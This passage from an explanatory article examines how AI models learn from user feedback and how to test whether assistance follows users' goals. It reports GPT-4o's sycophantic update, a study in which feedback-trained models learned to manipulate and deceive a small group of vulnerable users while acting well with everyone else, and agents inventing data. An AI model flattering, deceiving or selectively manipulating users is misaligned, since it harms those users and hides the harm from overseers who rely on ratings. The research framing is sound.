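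They then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model judged that revision better in only 34% of the cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie. The judge seemed to give too much weight to style and structure.

These figures for real conversations are uncertain because a model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24. The researchers therefore also planted errors in good answers, so that they knew what needed fixing, and kappa for these cases was 0.81. For Gemini 3 Flash, when only one answer had been corrected, the judge preferred it in 55% of these cases, so the bias is probably real.

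This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' negative result, since they also used models as judges. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps fix the answer it refers to, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether training on feedback improves answers to other people's questions. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the second message is very useful for revising that recipe, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan dish. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove such personal requests, and the model classified only 48% of the feedback as relevant to everyone asking the same question.

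### When approval replaces the goal

A system that learns to earn approval will help its users only as long as they approve of what helps them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

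In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of other rewards. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after favourable results in tests with users. Like the new reward, those tests largely measured users' immediate reactions, so they were unlikely to reveal that the reward was the problem.

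A system trained on user feedback can also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

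Average feedback can hide manipulation of a small group of users. Suppose 60% of ordinary users give positive feedback, and manipulation raises the rate among the vulnerable 2% from 60% to 100%. The overall rate rises only to 60.8%, which looks like a slight improvement. But training rewards the model for each conversation separately, and manipulating a vulnerable user raises the chance of positive feedback by 40 percentage points. If the model can recognise such users from what they write, it has a strong incentive to manipulate them and no incentive to change its behaviour with others.

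This study used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. But it does show that developers need to look for harm among small groups as well as in the average. That is difficult when the people affected are pleased with the answers and don't complain.

### Treating feedback as evidence

One remedy is to use feedback to estimate whether an answer served the user's goal, instead of treating approval as the goal. Suppose a plain answer and a flattering one each have a 50% chance of helping. The table shows how often users would click thumbs-up.

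| | If the answer helped | If it failed | Overall | Probability that it helped, given a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 10% | 2% | 6% | 83% |
| Flattering answer | 12% | 8% | 10% | 60% |

A system that maximises thumbs-up would choose the flattering answer because it gets more of them. One that estimates the user's goal would treat a thumbs-up as weaker evidence when the answer was flattering, and would have no reason to flatter. But it would need the percentages in the first two columns, which ratings alone can't provide, so someone has to find out what happened to a sample of users.

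Such a system should also limit how widely it applies what it learns. The request for a vegan recipe is evidence about that person's goal for that meal. If they ask for vegan food repeatedly, the requests become evidence about their habits, but still provide little evidence about what anyone else wants. The correction of a factual error can be applied more widely because it helps everyone who asks the question.

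### Using what the feedback says

The content of a complaint is often much more useful than the fact that the user complained. In the test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
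| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly lower figures for Qwen (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback), but the gain is similar. Even a bare statement that something was wrong helped, presumably because it prompted the model to check its answer more carefully. The more detailed feedback was always correct, since the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback. A real user might "correct" something that was right, and always complying would then make the answer worse. An assistant should instead compare the complaint with its other evidence and explain any disagreement.

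After a user clicks thumbs-down, the interface could show a short list of reasons, such as "not what I asked for", "incorrect" and "too long". Choosing one would take only one more click, but each extra step reduces the number of people who respond. The developer would get more informative feedback from a smaller and possibly less typical group.

### Waiting for the outcome

Delaying judgement can help when an answer pleases the user at first but turns out badly. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. *UserRL* (2025) supports a modest version of this idea. In its experiments with simulated users, scoring the whole conversation trained agents better than scoring each turn separately. CollabLLM's training, described earlier, also rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation.

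A coding assistant could check whether its code is still in use a week later, and a travel assistant could ask how the trip went. Flattering the user is less likely to improve these signals than to earn a thumbs-up, but satisfaction can be misleading even after a month if the user never learns that the advice was bad.

Waiting for outcomes makes learning slower and less precise. If a program fails a week after the assistant edited it, the cause may be something the user changed in the meantime. Many users will never report back, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Checking outcomes may also require the system to monitor what people do after the conversation ends, which some will reasonably refuse. When a user deletes a word the assistant wrote, that immediate correction is usually enough. Waiting is more worthwhile for advice about health, money or relationships, which the user may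 not be able to judge when they receive it.

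## Testing whether the help follows the user

A copilot can have a high success rate without following its user. On a screen with four equally likely targets, where the cursor selects any target it touches, a copilot that steered to a random target would make a selection on every trial, and a quarter of its selections would be correct. If the researchers counted every selection as a success, this copilot would score 100% without any EEG signal from the user.

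A better test varies what the user wants and checks whether the result changes with it. Researchers can assign unusual goals or change the goal partway through. They can also replace the user's commands with random ones, separate wrong results from unfinished ones, and compare users of different skill levels.

### Random commands

Feeding the copilot random commands measures its success floor, the share of trials in which it reaches the assigned target without the user's help. In the example, the floor is 25%, so a user who succeeds 40% of the time with the copilot has added only 15 percentage points. Luck also matters in small studies. In 32 trials, random commands would reach the right target eight times on average, but in about 4% of such studies they would reach it at least 13 times, so 12 successes would be weak evidence that the user contributed anything.

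The type of random command matters. Independent random "left" and "right" commands mostly cancel out, whereas a real EEG decoder often repeats the same error several times in a row. Replaying commands from the user's earlier trials, randomly paired with targets, is more realistic. Researchers should also test with no command at all. The diffusion copilot described earlier landed a simulated spacecraft in the right place 27% of the time when the player's command was always zero.

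The floor can differ between targets. A copilot that always goes to the nearest target has a floor of 100% for that target and zero for the rest. If researchers assigned the nearest target in 70% of trials, this copilot would score 70% overall. They can avoid this by assigning every target equally often and reporting results for each one.

### Rare and missing goals

In everyday use, some goals are much more common than others, and a copilot with a good prior will do better on average. The average can hide what happens to the rest. Take two copilots whose users have a common goal 90% of the time:

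| | Correct on common goals | Correct on rare goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copilot | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Second copilot | 88% | 85% | 87.7% |

The first has the higher average, but the second would be far better for someone who often wants unusual things. A test with only common goals would not reveal this.

The researchers should also assign some goals missing from the copilot's list and compare people's performance with and without assistance. When Belsare and colleagues did this, participants performed worse with the copilot than with a joystick alone. They had already practised with a copilot that made errors by design, so they knew they might have to resist the copilot. People without that practice might have struggled more.

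### Changing the goal midway

Researchers can test how the copilot responds to a change of mind by lighting up a new target partway through a trial, at a moment the user can't predict. They measure how long the cursor or arm takes to start heading steadily towards the new target. People need time to react even without a copilot, so the same users should also do the test with it switched off. If someone takes three seconds to recover alone and eight with the copilot, the copilot has added five seconds to the recovery time.

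Late changes of target are usually the hardest, because by then the copilot assigns a high probability to the original target and may have most of the control. The new target should therefore appear early in some trials and late in others. Some trials should have no change, so researchers can count how often decoding errors make the copilot switch goals by mistake.

### Wrong results and unfinished ones

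Two copilots can have the same success rate and fail in very different ways.

| | Right target | Wrong target | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious copilot | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Hasty copilot | 70% | 28% | 2% |

If the user loses one minute when time runs out and ten minutes after a wrong selection, the cautious copilot wastes 0.75 minutes per trial on average and the hasty one wastes 2.82. If the user loses one minute after either kind of failure, the two copilots waste the same amount of time on average. The success rate alone therefore isn't enough to choose between them.

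When users can correct mistakes, researchers should report the first attempt as well as the final result. The UCLA participant's 10 successes in 32 trials and his 93% measured these two things. Retries can also hide failures. Belsare and colleagues let participants try again if they knocked an object over or pushed it out of reach, and reported the six failures of this kind separately from the completion times. All three failures in the pick-and-place task happened with assistance on, but three are too few to show that the assistance caused them.

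### Skilled and weak users

If a copilot follows its user, a skilled user should normally get better results with it than a weak one. These are success rates for two more imaginary copilots:

| | Alone | With the first copilot | With the second copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak user | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Skilled user | 90% | 70% | 95% |

The first copilot gives both people the same result, which suggests that their commands hardly matter. It helps the weak user more than the second copilot does, but it makes the skilled user perform worse. Equal scores near 100% would be less worrying, because skill makes little difference on an easy task, but the researchers would then need a harder one.

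Participants should include people who would use the device. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers often design EEG-controlled devices such as wheelchairs for people with disabilities but test them only on healthy people. The choice of tasks also matters. Fernández pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that the UCLA tasks did not simulate activities of daily living.

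### The same tests in conversation

Each test has a version for language models.

| Test | What the user does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | Sends "please sort this out" whatever the hidden goal is | The model delivers finished work without asking anything |
| Rare goal | Asks for a CV with the oldest job first | The newest job comes first |
| Change of goal | Says halfway through that a report for investors is now for schoolchildren | Parts still address investors |
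| Wrong result | Asks for a sales summary when the sales file is missing | The model presents invented figures as real |
| Different users | Makes the same request in different styles of English | Some people get worse results |

The uninformative message gives a baseline here too. If a coding agent passes 30% of a benchmark's tests after being told only "please fix this", the files alone were enough to get that score. Working from the files is useful, but those passes aren't evidence that the agent can follow what a user says.

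Tests should count an invented sales summary separately from an honest report that the file is missing, but many benchmarks don't. τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, gives a point only if the final database matches the expected result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these points with the judgements of people who had played the customer. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that earned no point as successful, and 33% of those that earned one as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The scoring also doesn't distinguish failing from correctly refusing a request that broke the company's rules. Participants may have missed some mistakes, and τ-bench contains known errors, so researchers need both measures.

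### How far simulated users can be trusted

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, as in many of the studies described earlier. Zhou and colleagues checked how realistic this is by having 451 people and 31 simulated users do the 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often when most general-purpose models played the user, up to 77.8%.

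The simulated users made the agent's job easier. People often wrote short messages and gave details only when they needed to, whereas the models simulating them tended to give names and order numbers at the start. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o was polite in 49%. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while some models politely tried another approach.

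More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A 2025 study by Naous and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, also found that better assistants don't make better simulated users. Instructions may not solve the problem either. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

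A simulated user can also give a realistic average while being wrong about individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected 18 retail tasks on which a GPT-4o agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent's average was fairly close, at 45.2%. But its success rate with people was 30.8% on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

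How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first gap. They ran each task five times with the simulated user, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks were therefore probably just hard. The second gap is harder to explain this way, although each difficulty level included only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap remained when the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The simulated user's results also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of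 African American Vernacular English, so a test without real people could have missed the gap.

Changing the simulated user can change a benchmark score even if the agent stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time across all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated both the agent and the simulated user could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

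*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks, rather than customer service, and again found large differences. Combining two simulated users with different strengths gave a more realistic range of behaviour than using either alone.

Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults and comparing many versions of an assistant. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people try a smaller set of tasks, to check that the version that did best in simulation still does best. This check is especially important for clarifying questions, which look less useful than they are if the simulated user volunteers every detail.

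### What users say about control

People sometimes prefer to do more of the work themselves, even if the machine does it better. Collier and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot over three weeks. Full automation took significantly less effort than manual control, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Collier and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of robot feeding by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, in which participants with impaired mobility tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

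The way a machine takes control may matter as much as how much control it takes. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, cite research in which users were often frustrated when it was obvious that the system had taken control. The team therefore designed a robotic arm that combines the user's commands with the system's throughout the movement instead of switching between them.

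Other people want more automation. Collier and colleagues gave 24 participants a dial that set the copilot's share of control, from none to all, as they picked up objects with a robot arm. The average setting was close to full automation in about 20% of the 192 trials, around 50% in just over half, and zero in only 5%. However, the dial was at 50% before participants chose a setting, which may have drawn them towards the middle. In two thirds of trials, they didn't change the setting after the trial began, perhaps because using the dial took too much attention. Automation may also have been more appealing because this copilot was given the target in advance.

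Belsare and colleagues found both preferences in one group. Most participants preferred the camera-based copilot for putting bottles on a shelf. They rated its helpfulness at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.2 for the joystick alone. They rated the joystick higher for control, 6.2 compared with 4.6, but that difference was not statistically significant. Three of the 18 participants preferred the joystick in every task, including one in which another copilot knew exactly where all the objects were.

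*Preserving Sense of Agency* surveyed 21 people and found that having a third party program or operate a household robot reduced their sense of agency more than having the robot act autonomously. Letting users program the robot themselves increased it. The participants were young, mostly women, and from one American university, and they answered questions about robots rather than living with one.

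### Feeling in control and being in control

A user can feel in control of a copilot that ignores their commands. If a copilot always moves the arm to the nearest cup, a woman who usually wants that cup has little reason to suspect that her commands have no effect. She would find out only when she wanted a different cup.

Conversely, a copilot might correct a man's commands so often that he feels he has lost control, even though he may reach the cup he wants far more reliably than before. Researchers therefore have to measure both the user's feeling of control and his actual influence.

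The simplest way to measure the feeling is to ask participants about it. After some of the trials, Collier and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including one that the arm moved as if it was obeying their will. Another method relies on people's tendency to underestimate the delay between an action and its effect when they caused the effect. The participant presses a button, something moves a moment later, and they estimate the delay.

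Collier and colleagues also propose measuring the angle between the user's command and the executed movement, which a robot could calculate as it moves. If the user pushes left and the arm goes straight ahead, the angle is 90 degrees. Users tended to have a weaker sense of agency when the angle was larger. But the angle measures how closely the movement matches the command, not whether the command influenced it. When the woman wants the nearest cup, even the copilot that ignores her produces an angle close to zero.

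To measure a user's influence, researchers can start from the same position several times, assign the user a different cup each time, and see whether the result changes. With four equally likely cups, the earlier formula gives zero bits per choice for a copilot that is right 25% of the time and 0.64 bits for one that is right 70% of the time. Researchers can also replay a recorded trial in simulation with one command changed, such as a push to the left instead of the right. If the arm still goes to the same cup, the change in that command made no difference to the result.

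### Disempowerment in real conversations

In ordinary conversations, users have no assigned goal that researchers can check the result against. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, instead looked for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgement. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

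The researchers consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense. Because a conversation seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, including the emojis and when to send them, and seemed to send them almost unchanged.

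A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked with summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, often because the assistant had confirmed what the user already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. The risk also varied by subject, with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

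The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

User ratings would not have revealed much of this. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that developers use in training to predict which answers people prefer.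 Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers.

The share of rated conversations with the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people were giving ratings.

The rates are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues believe they undercounted harm, because people who regret something may never tell the assistant, but the rating model's errors could also have inflated the rates. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a few errors matter. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The study also covers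 only one company's assistant, and the researchers could see each conversation only in isolation.

A single conversation often can't show whether the help followed the user. Two people might each ask an assistant to write an entire apology to a friend, then send it unchanged. One might have known exactly what she wanted to say but struggled to write it, while the other went along with a draft that apologized for something he didn't regret. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking both people a few weeks later whether they still agree with what they sent.
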